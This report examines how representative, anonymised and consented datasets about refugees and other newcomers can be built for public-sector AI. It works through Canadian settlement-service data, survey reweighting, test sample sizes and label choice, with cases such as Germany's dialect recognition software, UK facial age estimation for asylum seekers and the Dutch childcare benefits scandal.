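# Datasets about marginalised groups for public-sector AI: representation, anonymisation and consent

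## The data agencies hold about newcomers and what AI developers want from it

Public agencies, and the charities and other organisations that deliver services for them, keep records on the people they serve. These records tend to be most detailed for the people who need the most help. Much of a government's information about refugees, people on social assistance or people with disabilities comes from forms they filled in to get a service. Many of these people belong to marginalised groups, groups whose legal status, poverty, ethnicity, language, disability or history leaves them with less power over institutions than others have.

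Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) for public services want data about these groups. A tool trained on records that include few refugees may work badly for refugees, so there is a case for better data. But the same data can expose a person to an abusive relative, an employer or a government. People who depend on a service also cannot easily refuse when a worker asks for their details.

In Canada, for example, settlement services help newcomers (the usual Canadian term for recently arrived immigrants and refugees) with things like English classes, housing and work. Several hundred organisations deliver these services with federal money, and all report to one federal data system.

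### How settlement services work

Governments fund most of these services, and community organisations deliver them under contract (Seidle, 2026, *Migrant integration services in Canada*). The main funder is the federal immigration department, Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada (IRCC), and the organisations it funds are known as service provider organisations. They assess clients' needs, refer them to other services, give information about life in Canada, test and teach English and French, help with finding work and introduce people to their local community. Quebec runs its own services with a federal grant, which was $867.3 million in 2024–25, so its clients fall outside the federal programme.

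Who appears in the federal data depends on who is eligible for the services. Permanent residents, resettled refugees and people whose refugee claims Canada has accepted can use them. People still waiting for a decision on a refugee claim mostly cannot, though Ontario's own, smaller programmes do accept them. Seidle counts 295,819 pending claims at the end of September 2025. Since April 2026, economic immigrants have lost access six years after becoming permanent residents, and the limit drops to five years in April 2027.

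The sector is also short of money. IRCC set the 2026–27 budget for settlement and resettlement at $935.7 million, 9.5 per cent below its earlier plan for that year. Even before that cut, 69 per cent of 48 organisations in the Toronto region expected to lay off staff. Tight funding is probably part of why software that saves staff time appeals to the sector.

### One client's record

Suppose a newly arrived resettled refugee visits a service provider organisation. A settlement worker does her intake assessment, using questions based on IRCC's *National Standardized Assessment Template for NAARS* (Needs and Assets Assessment and Referrals Service, the formal name for intake and referral).

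The template's 90 numbered items cover her languages, schooling and work, whether she needs food or clothing, whether she feels safe at home, and whether she has experienced racism since arriving. There is also space for the names and birth dates of her husband and children. The worker can skip questions that do not fit her situation, except those with an asterisk, whose answers the organisation must send to IRCC. These include the questions about her languages, education and safety at home. Her answers about urgent medical concerns, mental health and housing stay with the organisation, as do the worker's own notes, so the local file on her is much fuller than the federal one.

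The template ends with a points score, which is already a simple referral tool. Having only basic English or French adds five points, as does having no social contacts in Canada. At nine points or more, the worker should consider referring the newcomer to a case management provider, which gives closer support to people with several lasting problems. However, "displaced or living in a refugee camp" describes both the three-point and the five-point level for previous living conditions, so two careful workers could score the same history differently. A model trained on past scores would learn from those differences.

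Every month the organisation reports the services she received to iCARE, the Immigration Contribution Agreement Reporting Environment. Staff can type in the entries or upload them from the organisation's own database. About 75 per cent of client records came by bulk upload in 2022/23, according to IRCC's *Settlement Program Core Data Sources*. Each entry includes a client number, the type of service, the dates, the topics covered, the location, whether the service was online or in person, and any extra support such as childcare. For language classes, the organisation adds her level and attendance.

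In the template's location field, the worker enters the postal code where the client received the service or, for online services, the organisation's postal code. A client who lives in a distant town and takes classes online could therefore be mistaken for someone who lives near the organisation.

The client number matters most because IRCC uses the same number in her immigration file, so the department can link each service to her immigration category, age, gender and country of birth. IRCC's *Info Source*, a public register of the personal information the department holds, lists other fields taken from immigration files, including mother tongue, citizenship, marital status, intended occupation and destination city. IRCC may keep the iCARE records for up to 21 years. It can use them for planning, monitoring, audits and research, and can share them with researchers it has authorised and with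 Statistics Canada, which has its own linked immigration database.

In 2023/24 iCARE recorded 4.66 million services to 708,000 clients by 481 organisations, or between six and seven services per client. *Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada's 2024–25 Departmental Results Report* gives newer figures of slightly over 690,000 newcomers and more than 550 partner organisations in 2024, though the two counts may not define an organisation in the same way. These figures mostly describe the services people received. It is much harder to tell from them whether a referral led to a job or a safer home, and IRCC runs a separate Newcomer Outcomes Survey to learn how people are doing.

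IRCC's *Gathering Information to better meet the needs of newcomers to Canada*, an undated notice for clients, explains that the organisation passes their details to IRCC, which combines them with their immigration application. It also promises that IRCC will not use the information "for any other purpose without your consent". On the iCARE website, IRCC's *Important Notices* remind staff to make such a document available, a weaker duty than going through it with the client. The federal Privacy Act binds IRCC directly, and the department extends its safeguarding duties to the organisations through their funding agreements, as IRCC's *Privacy and Security Requirements for Funding Recipients* (2020) sets out.

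### The call for better datasets

In *Human-Centered AI Applications for Canada's Immigration Settlement Sector*, Nejadgholi, Molamohammadi and colleagues (2024) make the fullest argument for AI in this sector. They began with ten open-ended interviews and consultations with community organisers, agency staff, IRCC employees, communication consultants and academics. They then held a workshop at a 2023 national conference on immigration, partly to check what they had heard with a wider group.

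They also searched Google Scholar for papers from January 2020 to April 2024 that matched both an immigration keyword and an AI keyword, and got 1,362 results. They used GPT-4, an OpenAI language model, to judge from each title and a short snippet whether the paper actually applied AI to an immigration problem. That left 242 papers, which they checked and sorted by hand. Most of the work was meant to help governments and international bodies forecast migration, manage borders, process asylum claims and track hate speech, and very little of it dealt with settlement.

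The researchers checked the papers that GPT-4 kept, but they do not report checking the 1,120 it rejected, and a title and a snippet can be poor evidence of what a paper does. The exact size of the gap is therefore uncertain, but it seems fairly clear that there is one, because they also searched manually and still found only limited work on settlement.

Nejadgholi and colleagues concluded from the interviews and workshop that agencies have plenty of information-heavy work that AI could lighten. For referrals, for example, they suggested software that predicts needs from client information, proposes referrals and learns from outcomes, while staff keep the final judgement. They left out community connections and the first help that refugees get on arrival, because agencies told them how much personal contact matters there.

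They also found that agencies often lack the systems to build useful databases and have little concrete guidance on organising the data they hold. They therefore call for "representative, anonymized, and ethically sourced datasets" on newcomers' needs, challenges and successes. They want service provider organisations to invest in secure, standardised data systems, and governments to fund representative datasets over the long term.

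This recommendation is reasonable, but the researchers did not build such a dataset or try out a tool. They give no criteria for deciding whether a dataset is representative or anonymised. They ask for explicit consent and data minimisation (collecting only what a stated purpose requires). They do not say what an agency should do when these aims conflict.

### What agencies do with AI in 2026

Actual use seems much more modest than these plans. *Environmental Scan* (Berinstein and Saunders, 2024) reports on an October 2024 survey of a partnership of organisations in Scarborough, in the east of Toronto. Eight replied, a response rate of 14.8 per cent. Of the seven that answered a question about AI use, two had adopted it, two were exploring it and two knew of staff who used free tools on their own. The tasks they named were mostly writing and administration, and none used AI for intake, referrals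 or job matching.

There is little evidence from 2026, but it supports the same conclusion. *Refugee agencies explore AI benefits* (Amundson, 2026) reports on two Catholic agencies. Catholic Crosscultural Services in Toronto, which served over 50,000 clients in 2025, was exploring Microsoft's Copilot assistant, hoping to free staff for outreach. Catholic Social Services in Edmonton had been piloting an AI interpretation tool, the Vasco V4, since January. Its workers tested the tool on scripts in different languages for several months before using it with clients. They started with lower-risk cases and with people who knew enough English to notice a mistake. This order is sensible for safety, but it means the first evidence from real use comes from the clients who need an interpreter least. The agency's vice-president for settlement, Eoin Murray, also wants AI to compile case notes.

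Canadian non-profits in general report wider use of AI. In Imagine Canada's *The State of AI Adoption in Canadian Nonprofits* (January 2026), a survey that was not about settlement agencies, 80 per cent of respondents said their organisation used AI in some way, and half of those organisations used it for three or fewer activities.

AI referral tools in this sector therefore seem to be more often proposed than used so far. In the opinion piece *Don't Let AI Replace Settlement Workers*, immigration policy researcher Kazemzadeh (2026) supports using AI for routine information, navigation and basic triage, with people handling complex cases and legal referrals.

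### What a developer would do with the data

"Data for AI" covers several different needs, and an agency that runs them together may hand over far more than a project requires.

Training a model means adjusting its internal numbers until its outputs match a set of examples. For a referral tool, each example would be a past client's intake answers, the referrals that workers made, and ideally a record of whether those referrals helped. Training usually takes many examples, and a pattern that occurs in only a few of them may have little effect on the model.

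Testing means running the model on cases that were not in its training data and comparing the results with answers someone trusts. A test can use far fewer records than training, but they have to be accurate, and each group needs enough of them to reveal the model's errors for that group. Past referrals are not always reliable answers to compare against. A worker may have sent a client to the only course with a free place, or missed a problem because no interpreter was available. An agency might need experienced staff to review a sample of cases and decide what the right referral would have been.

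Other tools look up documents while they are running. If a client wants an evening English class, the software can search a directory of local services and pass the relevant entry to a language model, which writes the reply. This requires an accurate, current directory but often no past client records. Much of what newcomers ask for can probably be handled this way. But if a developer connects the tool to client files, it can reveal whatever is in them.

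Structured records, like most of the entries in iCARE, have fixed fields such as language, date and type of service. They are easy to count and compare but leave out most of the reasons behind a decision. Those reasons are more often in case notes, where a worker might write that a client stopped attending class because her husband objected, or that a particular landlord had threatened her. Such notes could help a referral tool a great deal, but details that identify a client can appear almost anywhere in them. Interpretation and pronunciation tools need recorded speech that includes their users' accents, while a tool that reads documents needs scans or photographs. A voice or a face can identify someone even without a name attached.

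### An invented agency

A hypothetical service provider organisation has 12,000 clients. Sixty of them speak Tigrinya, a language of Eritrea and northern Ethiopia, and six of those live in one small town. The organisation wants a tool that reads a client's intake answers and suggests referrals, which a settlement worker can accept or ignore.

The 60 Tigrinya speakers make up 0.5 per cent of the agency's clients, and the six in the town make up 0.05 per cent. If the agency sets aside a random fifth of its records for testing, it can expect about 12 Tigrinya speakers in the test set, perhaps one of them from the town. A tool that made useless suggestions to all 60 could still be right for 99.5 per cent of clients.

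The six are also close to being too few to appear in official statistics. IRCC hides values from 0 to 5 in the data for its *2025 Departmental Results Report* and rounds the rest to the nearest multiple of 5. A count of six would appear as 5, and if one person moved away, the count would be hidden.

The agency faces three demands. It has to represent its Tigrinya speakers well enough for the tool to work for them, which is a reason to collect more about them and to keep language and town in the data. It also has to prevent anyone from working out who the six are, which may mean removing language or town. Finally, it has to ask their permission to use the details they gave to get English classes or help with housing, and the worker who would ask is also the person who arranges that help.

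## What it means for a dataset to represent a group

The invented agency has to represent its 60 Tigrinya speakers well, but "representative" has no agreed meaning. *Data Representativity for Machine Learning and AI Systems* (Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard, 2022) reviewed how researchers use the word and found two uses that often conflict. In the first, a representative dataset contains every group in its true proportion. In the second, it includes the full variety of the population, so small groups may make up a larger share of the dataset than of the population. Some of the reviewed papers called their data representative without justification.

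An agency planning an AI tool can divide representation into four requirements. The dataset must include members of the group (coverage), and enough of them to train or test a model (numbers). Its fields must be accurate for them (measurement), and its recorded outcomes, such as "found work", must match the outcomes the tool is meant to use (labels). A representation gap is a shortfall in any of these, and a dataset can do well on one and badly on another.

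### How each requirement can fail

People waiting for a decision on a refugee claim are mostly missing from iCARE, because they cannot use the services. Nejadgholi and colleagues add that irregular migrants, who lack legal permission to stay, often rely on unofficial channels for information. Whether these gaps in coverage matter depends on who the tool is for. The data for a referral tool used only with the agency's clients has to cover only people like those clients, but the data for a model used to plan services for a whole city also has to cover people who have never used the agency.

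A dataset can cover nearly all of a population and still include too few people from some groups to analyse them reliably. *Assessment of IRCC Settlement Service Impacts* (Foltin, Appiah Minta and Hui, 2022) uses linked immigration, tax and settlement records for 153,050 adults who arrived in 2014 and lived outside Quebec, nearly everyone of working age who arrived that year and stayed. Some demographic groups made up only 0.02 per cent of this cohort, or about 30 people. There were also too few refugees to analyse every characteristic reliably for them alone, so the researchers combined them with other immigrants.

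The same records had measurement problems. For some years, the database coded newcomers with no education information as "0" or "None", so a doctor with an incomplete form would have looked like someone who had never been to school. Statisticians later filled these gaps with estimates from similar people, but Foltin and colleagues treated the estimates as missing because using them could substantially change the results. They also found a client with 111 information and orientation services in one month, and "a handful" of people who had apparently died before their services began. At most 0.16 per cent of service users had more services in a month than there were working days, and duplicate entries probably explain many of these cases.

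Accuracy also depends on what people gain by answering carefully. *The Datafication of Care in Public Homelessness Services* (2025) found that homeless clients had little reason to give consistent answers at intake, because beds and housing were so scarce that consistent answers did not necessarily help them get a place. A settlement client who has already heard that the English class is full may also see little reason to answer carefully.

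Labels can mislead even when every field is accurate. KM4S's *Welcoming Infrastructures* (2025), a summary of a doctoral study of Canadian settlement work, describes pressure on workers to meet targets by placing clients in temporary jobs, sometimes against the clients' long-term goals. If a nurse takes a temporary factory job, the label "placed in employment" is accurate, but a tool trained to count it as a successful referral would learn to recommend factory jobs to nurses.

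### Why matching population shares is the wrong test

The most common check, comparing a group's share of the dataset with its share of the population, is not sufficient. A random fifth of the agency's records would have the right share of Tigrinya speakers, but only about 12 of them.

A sample can deliberately over-represent some groups and still give accurate estimates for the population. *Representativeness in Statistics, Politics, and Machine Learning* (Chasalow and Levy, 2021) traces how statisticians gave up the idea that everyone needs an equal chance of selection. After Jerzy Neyman's work in 1934, they instead needed to know each person's chance, so that the analysis could correct for it.

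Chasalow and Levy also point out that no sample can match the population on every variable, because it would have to match every combination of variables too. Suppose the agency wanted to match ten languages, five age bands, two genders and eight immigration categories. That makes 800 combinations, with an average of 15 clients in each, and many would have none. *Statement 19* of the Australian government's AI standard tells agencies to measure how representative their data are and to consider people who belong to several groups, such as someone with a disability who also comes from a linguistic minority. This is good advice, but the standard sets no minimum number, and an agency this size may have one such client or none.

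### The Newcomer Outcomes Survey

IRCC's Newcomer Outcomes Survey goes to immigrants whether or not they used settlement services. The 2022 and 2023 waves are a good example because IRCC published the population figures beside the responses. IRCC's *Settlement and resettlement data, research and reports* also lists newer results, for 2024.

According to IRCC's *Newcomer Outcomes Survey (NOS) Essentials*, the survey's two waves went to about 2.1 million adults who became permanent residents between 2015 and 2022, and received 153,247 responses, or about 7 per cent. IRCC says the respondents' demographics were within five percentage points of the population's, with some exceptions. These included people aged 18 to 34, people with secondary education or less and people who spoke neither English nor French on arrival, all of whom were under-represented.

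The gaps look larger when one divides the responses in each group by the number of newcomers in it:

| Group at admission | Share of newcomers | Share of respondents | Response rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| English only | 74% | 75% | 7.3% |
| English and French | 8% | 12% | 10.3% |
| Neither language | 12% | 7% | 4.5% |
| University or higher | 33% | 41% | 8.8% |
| Secondary or less | 23% | 15% | 4.9% |
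| Government-assisted refugees | 3% | 2% | 5.4% |

People who spoke both official languages were more than twice as likely to respond as people who spoke neither. The five-point rule is also a weak test for small groups. Government-assisted refugees are 3 per cent of newcomers, so the gap would have been within five points even if none of them had replied.

A large sample makes random error small, here about a quarter of a percentage point for a typical question, but it does not reduce the chance that the 93 per cent who did not answer differ from the 7 per cent who did. IRCC's comment that "response rate is less important with the large and robust sample size" is therefore right only about random error. IRCC's *Newcomer Outcomes Survey 2022+2023 Results Ontario* (2024) is more careful, warning that the responses are unweighted, that nobody knows whether the respondents are representative,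 and that the survey should be "a guide, not a plan".

IRCC invited only permanent residents with a valid email address, so some people never had the chance to answer. It gives the same figure, about 2.1 million, for adults admitted and for people invited, so it is hard to tell how many had no usable address. People whose immigration files held an old email address or a relative's may also never have seen the invitation. Offering the survey in several languages reduced the language barrier. IRCC's *Online survey of newcomers to Canada* (2023) lists nine languages, including Tigrinya, and the 2024 notice lists thirteen. But a Tigrinya speaker still had to read well enough to complete a 20-minute online form.

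### What reweighting can repair

Reweighting means counting some answers more than others so that the totals match the population. In the Newcomer Outcomes Survey, each respondent who spoke neither official language would count about 1.6 times, and everyone else about 0.95 times.

Suppose that half of the respondents who spoke neither language had trouble getting services, compared with a fifth of everyone else. The unweighted result would be 22.2 per cent and the weighted result 23.6 per cent, so reweighting would correct the mix of languages. But if the people who did not reply were worse off, and 70 per cent of all newcomers who spoke neither language had trouble, the true figure would be 26 per cent. Weighting by language could not correct that error. Weighting also cannot represent a group with no respondents, because there are no answers to weight.

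IRCC's *2022-23 Newcomer Services Campaign Advertising Campaign Evaluation Tool (ACET) Methodological Report* (2023) describes a smaller survey of 506 online interviews with newcomers before an advertising campaign. Only 60 were with women aged 24 to 34. Matching their share of the population would have required about 150, so each of these women was counted 2.5 times. Each man aged 35 or over was counted 0.44 times.

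Such uneven weights make the estimates less precise. By a standard approximation, the 506 weighted interviews contain about as much information as 314 unweighted ones, so the margin of error is closer to 5.5 points than the 4.4 in the report. The report's conclusion that bias from non-response was probably minimal also seems too confident, given how few young women answered. The survey was only in English and French, so weighting could not make up for the absence of newcomers who read neither.

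### How many clients a test needs

Suppose the referral tool makes a bad suggestion for 10 per cent of clients. The agency does not know this and wants to estimate it from a test. The rough 95 per cent margin of error is

1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

where p is the error rate and n is the number of clients tested. With 12,000 clients the margin is about 0.5 percentage points. With 60 Tigrinya speakers it is about 8 points, so the agency could easily see an error rate anywhere from 2 to 18 per cent.

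| Clients tested | Margin of error | Chance of seeing no errors at all |
|---|---|---|
| 12,000 (all clients) | ±0.5 points | practically zero |
| 2,400 (a random fifth) | ±1.2 points | practically zero |
| 60 (all Tigrinya speakers) | ±7.6 points | 0.2% |
| 12 (those in a random fifth) | formula unreliable | 28% |
| 6 (those in the small town) | formula unreliable | 53% |

The last column is the more worrying one for very small groups. The agency could test the tool on all six people in the town, find no mistakes, and still know almost nothing about how often the tool makes them.

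Comparing groups is harder still. If the tool were wrong for 20 per cent of Tigrinya speakers and 10 per cent of everyone else, the agency would want to know, but among 12 people that is the difference between roughly two mistakes and one. Reducing the margin of error to three percentage points would take about 384 Tigrinya speakers, more than six times as many as the agency has.

The agency is presumably buying the tool for future clients, and the 60 are a small sample for estimating how well it will work for them, even though they are all of the agency's current Tigrinya speakers. A test on all 60 has no sampling error only if the agency just wants to know how the tool did for those 60.

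### Oversampling

Oversampling means deliberately including more of a small group than its share of the population. If the agency could have experienced workers review 600 cases, a random selection would include about three Tigrinya speakers. The agency could instead include all 60 speakers and choose the other 540 cases at random from the remaining 11,940 clients.

The agency then has to weight the results to get an overall error rate. If the tool is wrong for 30 per cent of the Tigrinya speakers and 10 per cent of the others, the raw error rate in the 600 cases is 12 per cent, but the rate for the agency's actual mix of clients is 10.1 per cent. The agency should also report the error rate for Tigrinya speakers.

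Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard describe a large national health survey in the United States that oversampled Black people, Hispanic people and young adults and then weighted the answers. A national survey can recruit more people, but the agency has already included all 60 Tigrinya speakers in its records. If it tests the model on all of them, it has none left for training. It could instead divide them into five groups of 12 and train the model five times, each time leaving out one group for testing. It could also pool records with other agencies, which would give it more Tigrinya speakers' records but let more people see sensitive details.

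Developers also use "oversampling" to mean copying a small group's records so that the model gives them more weight in training. This sometimes helps, but ten copies of 60 records still describe only 60 people. If most of those 60 came through the same church sponsor, the model may learn patterns tied to the sponsor rather than to Tigrinya speakers. If any clients refuse to share their data, the group in the dataset becomes even smaller.

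### Records that change as trust grows

A person's record can depend on when she was asked and by whom, and collecting more records would not help much with this. Ekmekcioglu (2025), in *Toward Sustainable Data Governance in Refugee and Immigrant Serving Sector in Canada*, found that such inconsistency is common in settlement work. Some newcomers tell their full story early, but others need time to trust a worker, which a hurried intake interview rarely allows. Clients may also have to answer the same personal questions several times in one day because organisations cannot see each other's data, and some grow frustrated and share less.

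The records also differ between organisations. At some, workers barely have time to talk to a client after intake, while at others they build long relationships and keep fuller records. Staffing, digital skills and whether the office is urban or rural also affect the records. Ekmekcioglu asks which version an algorithm should rely on if workers record different information about the same person.

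The evidence comes from interviews, observation and documents, so it shows how records come to differ but not how often they do. KM4S reports that the doctoral study included 32 workers and 15 clients, few of them rural. This evidence is enough to take the problem seriously, and an agency could measure the problem's size by comparing clients' first answers with their later ones.

The latest version of a record is not always the best one for training a referral tool. Suppose a client says at intake that she feels safe at home, and three months later tells her worker that her husband hits her. If the agency overwrites the first answer, the model learns to suggest a women's shelter when the record says "unsafe", but the next client who doesn't disclose abuse at intake will be recorded as "safe", and the model may not suggest a shelter for her. The agency would do better to keep both answers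 with their dates, train the model on what workers knew at intake, and judge its suggestions against what they learned later. Even then, the intake data may not be enough to identify which "safe" answers are wrong.

### People who leave too many records

Over-recording is the opposite problem. Datasets cover much more of the lives of people who rely on public services than of people who do not. A newcomer who finds work through a cousin and pays for a private English course may not appear in the settlement data at all, while a refugee who gets the same help from an agency will have a series of entries.

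In IRCC's figures for 2015 to 2022, about 90 per cent of government-assisted refugees appear in the settlement records, compared with 28 per cent of economic principal applicants (the people whose skills or experience qualified the family to immigrate). Foltin and colleagues found a similar pattern in the 2014 cohort. About half had used a federally funded service by 2018, and refugees made up 14 per cent of the users but only 3 per cent of the non-users. The federal data leave out services with other funding, so non-users may still have had help from a province or a charity.

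People who don't appear in an agency's records may still need help. A model that predicts hardship from past use of services will partly predict who goes to public agencies, which is one way that data lead to tools that work better for some groups than for others.

Over-recording can also make a group look better represented than it is. Suppose each Tigrinya speaker has 20 service entries and every other client has six. Tigrinya speakers would then make up about 1.6 per cent of the entries, three times their share of clients, but there would still be only 60 of them. The agency should count people rather than entries, and should keep all of one person's entries in either the training set or the test set.

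### Whether the categories fit the people

All of these counts rest on the assumption that it makes sense to sort people into groups. Many people object to this, with some reason. A Tigrinya speaker born in Sudan to Eritrean parents might have Sudan as her country of birth, Eritrea as her citizenship and "Black" as her race. A worker could not tell from these whether she needs a Tigrinya interpreter or would prefer an Arabic one. Chasalow and Levy argue more generally that treating people as interchangeable members of a category is "approximate, value-laden, and at times, contested".

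IRCC has tried to make its survey categories less rigid. In 2022 it revised the race question to offer twelve named groups, a space to write in another and the option not to say. Respondents can choose several groups. But IRCC does not collect this information on all newcomers, so it cannot compare the survey's respondents with newcomers as a whole.

The reply to the objection is that a category can reveal that a tool is failing without fully describing a person. If the agency stopped recording language, it could no longer see those failures, and the Tigrinya speakers would be no better off. This reply seems right for testing, but it is a much weaker defence of using ethnicity or nationality to guess what one client needs, since the worker can usually ask her.

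More flexible categories also produce smaller groups. To get enough people for a test, the agency might merge Tigrinya, Amharic and Somali speakers into "East African languages". Good results in Somali could then make it hard to see that a tool fails in Tigrinya. The agency can reduce this risk by asking clients which language they want to use, keeping their original answers, and merging groups only when it runs an analysis. Anyone who doubts the grouping can then try a different one.

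## How gaps and errors in data produce unequal tools

Missing or inaccurate records cause some unequal errors, and better records can reduce them. People who call for more representative data are therefore partly right when they expect it to make tools fairer. But other errors come from what a tool predicts, or from what an agency does with the prediction, and more data about a group will not fix those.

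### Too few examples, or unsuitable ones

Training usually optimises a model for overall accuracy, which improves little when the model learns what suits a small group. Suppose a model suggests the same housing referral to everyone, and this is right for 80 per cent of the invented agency's other clients but only 20 per cent of its 60 Tigrinya speakers. If the model learned to suggest a different referral to the Tigrinya speakers that was right for 80 per cent of them, its overall accuracy would rise by just 0.3 percentage points.

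Germany's migration office, BAMF, has used dialect recognition software called DIAS on asylum seekers since 2017. Juliane Beck describes how it works in Verfassungsblog's *Where Are You Really From?* (2026). An applicant without reliable identity documents spends two or three minutes describing a picture over the phone in their mother tongue. The software compares the recording with its models of several dialects and gives each a probability, such as 85 per cent Gulf Arabic, 10 per cent Levantine and 5 per cent Maghrebi. Staff then consider whether the result fits the country the applicant named.

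DIAS covers five Arabic dialects, Dari and Persian, and BAMF says it uses the software only for people who speak one of these. But Beck points out that BAMF uses DIAS because it doubts where someone is from, so it can't always know beforehand which dialect they speak. People from border regions, speakers of minority dialects and people who have lived in several countries may not fit any of the models well. If the software divides 100 per cent among the dialects it knows, as in the example above, a speaker of Sudanese Arabic would still get a result suggesting they come from somewhere else.

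BAMF built the models from its own data and from recordings it bought, mostly from the Linguistic Data Consortium at the University of Pennsylvania. Linguists last checked the training data properly in 2023. BAMF gave short, evasive answers to a detailed information request, according to Verfassungsblog, so it is hard to tell how many speakers from each country the data include.

BAMF puts DIAS's recognition rate at "up to 85%", so the rate may be lower for some dialects. Even at 85%, the results could mislead staff. Suppose 950 of 1,000 applicants tell the truth about their origin, and every recognition error contradicts what the applicant said. DIAS would wrongly contradict about 142 truthful applicants and correctly contradict about 42 of the 50 others. More than three-quarters of its contradictions would be wrong.

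More recordings might help with dialects that DIAS recognises poorly, but some dialect boundaries are unclear. BAMF added Farsi, Dari and Pashto to DIAS in 2022. In AlgorithmWatch's *The BAMF's controversial dialect recognition software*, Mark Liberman, who directs the consortium that supplied most of the training data, said that drawing bright lines between them was "probably pretty much hopeless". He stressed that he was no expert on Persian languages. BAMF stopped using DIAS for Pashto in April 2023 but kept the other two. A German university evaluated the software in 2024, but the results were still unpublished in June 2026.

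### Estimating age from a face

The UK's interior ministry, the Home Office, plans to use facial age estimation on asylum seekers who say they are children but cannot prove it. Software would estimate a person's age from a photo, and an immigration officer would consider the estimate when deciding whether to treat them as a child. The ministry is testing the technology during 2026 and plans to introduce it at the border in 2027, according to its public guide, *Facial age estimation* (2026).

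Little is known about the training data. In a written answer to the UK Parliament (2026), a minister said that the German supplier, Cognitec, had trained the algorithm on millions of its own images, collected over several decades. The answer mentions "a broad range of ages, ethnicities, and genders" but gives no figures by nationality. Cognitec did not train the core model on Home Office data.

*Asylum by Algorithm*, an investigation by the non-profit newsroom Lighthouse Reports, gives more detail about the test data, drawing on a leaked internal Home Office evaluation from April 2025. The Home Office had tested seven algorithms on 2.5 million images, but Lighthouse Reports explains in its account of the methods that these were mostly visa and residence permit photos. Only about 500 people had photos from their first encounter with officials, when officers usually question someone's age.

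Those first photos were routinely worse than later photos of the same people. The Home Office could not tell whether the poor estimates came from the photos or from the effects of a hard journey on people's faces. The 2.5 million images therefore provide much less evidence about the planned use than one would expect from so many. Testing also requires people whose true age is known, while the Home Office wants the tool for people who can't prove theirs, and a larger test would not easily solve that problem.

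The best-performing algorithm in the evaluation, which may or may not have been Cognitec's, still overestimated teenagers' ages, on average putting 17-year-olds at over 18. Its average error for men from sub-Saharan Africa was double that for other groups, and for girls from the region it was 4.6 years.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has tested Cognitec's algorithm on American government photos. Lighthouse Reports analysed the results and found that the algorithm classed more than two-thirds of 16-year-olds as adults in webcam photos from the US border, and more than a third in higher-quality photos from immigration offices. Across NIST's datasets, it classed more than half of West African 16-year-olds as adults, compared with less than a quarter of Eastern European 16-year-olds.

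NIST's published breakdown (2026) leaves out some of the nationalities that matter most here. The arrival figures below come from the UK government's *How many people come to the UK via illegal entry routes* and cover the year to June 2026.

| Nationality | Share of small-boat arrivals | Region in NIST's breakdown |
|---|---|---|
| Eritrea | 18% | Not listed |
| Sudan | 13% | East Africa |
| Afghanistan | 13% | South Asia |
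| Somalia | 12% | East Africa |
| Iran | 11% | Not listed |

Eritreans may still be in the test data, since NIST says its immigration photos are of people born in more than 100 countries. But the regional results do not show how well the algorithm works for them. The East African results also combine people from five countries.

Better data would probably help somewhat. The gaps between groups are shrinking in the newest algorithms, according to Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains*. But the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Age Assurance Data Access Study* (2026), which looked at online age checks, found that experts disagreed about how far additional data would help. Some expected larger and more diverse datasets to produce fairer results. Others expected small gains at a high cost, because people age at different rates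 and the tools work poorly on darker skin in low light.

Good data on children are also hard to get. The industry experts in that study said existing collections of children's photos covered tens or at most hundreds of children. One suggested that a representative test set would need at least 15,000 people of all ages and cost about £750,000 to collect, and that a dataset large enough for training as well would cost roughly ten times that. In *UK Home Office should halt AI experiment on children seeking asylum* (2026), Human Rights Watch sees no basis for expecting better decisions unless the developer has trained the software specifically on asylum-seeking children. It also questions whether collecting their images would be lawful.

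The Home Office could reduce the harm without new data by raising the age at which the software classes someone as an adult. Fewer children would then be wrongly classed as adults, though more adults would be classed as children. The risk would fall for both West African and Eastern European children, but Lighthouse Reports found that the relative gap between them would widen. With a threshold of 18, a West African 16-year-old is more than twice as likely as an Eastern European 16-year-old to be classed as an adult, and with a threshold of 24, more than ten times as likely.

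Officers make many mistakes without the software too. Of the people they initially judged to be adults in the second half of 2025, 17 per cent later turned out to be children, according to POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology research office. The software could therefore help as an extra source of information. The Home Office says that officers will always make the decision and that it will treat people as children when their age is uncertain. But testing the software on photos can't show whether officers make better decisions with it.

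Another concern is the stage at which the tool would be used. Jha (2026) points out in *Classified Before Heard* that the first decision about age comes before a social worker is involved and usually before the young person has a lawyer. A child whom officers wrongly judge to be an adult can end up in adult accommodation or detention. More representative photos might make that mistake rarer, but would not make it easier for a child to challenge.

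### When the label measures the wrong thing

A group can be well represented in a dataset and still get worse results because the model predicts the wrong outcome. The best-known example is from American health care. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied software that helped choose patients for a programme that provided extra care. Their main analysis covered 6,079 Black patients and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital.

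The software did not use race. It predicted how much each patient's care would cost in the coming year, on the assumption that sicker patients cost more. Its predictions were about equally accurate for Black and white patients, but Black patients cost about $1,800 less a year than equally ill white patients, partly because they had less access to care. A Black patient therefore had to be sicker to get the same score. At the score where the hospital automatically identified patients for the programme, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and white patients had 3.8.

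The researchers then trained new models on the same patients with different labels. Black patients made up 14.1 per cent of the highest-risk group when the model predicted total cost, and 26.7 per cent when it predicted the number of active chronic conditions. The researchers also worked with the software's manufacturer on a label that combined health and cost, which reduced their measure of bias by 84 per cent in a national dataset.

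Adding more Black patients would probably not have helped much, because the model would only have become better at predicting their costs. This is strong evidence that choosing the right label can matter more than the size of a group in the data. The better label, a count of chronic conditions, can still miss some illness in people who rarely see a doctor, because they are less likely to have a diagnosis.

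Past use of settlement services would also be a poor label for need, because Tigrinya speakers may attend fewer appointments when there is no interpreter.

### When records become grounds for suspicion

Agencies also record some people's mistakes more often because they check those people more often. Suppose two groups each contain 1,000 people, and both make mistakes on 5 per cent of their benefit applications. An agency checks 400 people in the first group and finds 20 mistakes, and checks 100 in the second and finds 5. A model trained on data that counts everyone else as mistake-free would rate the first group as four times as risky. The agency could train the model only on people it had checked, but the data would then reflect officials' earlier choices about whom to investigate.

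In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, the tax authority wrongly treated thousands of parents as fraudsters and made many of them repay tens of thousands of euros. From 2013 it used a risk model to choose which applications staff would check by hand. One of the model's inputs was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality, as Amnesty International explained in *Xenophobic Machines* (2021). The Dutch data protection authority found in 2020 that this use of nationality was unlawful and discriminatory, and later fined the tax authority €2.75 million. The government resigned over the scandal in January 2021, and later governments have recognised tens of thousands of parents as victims.

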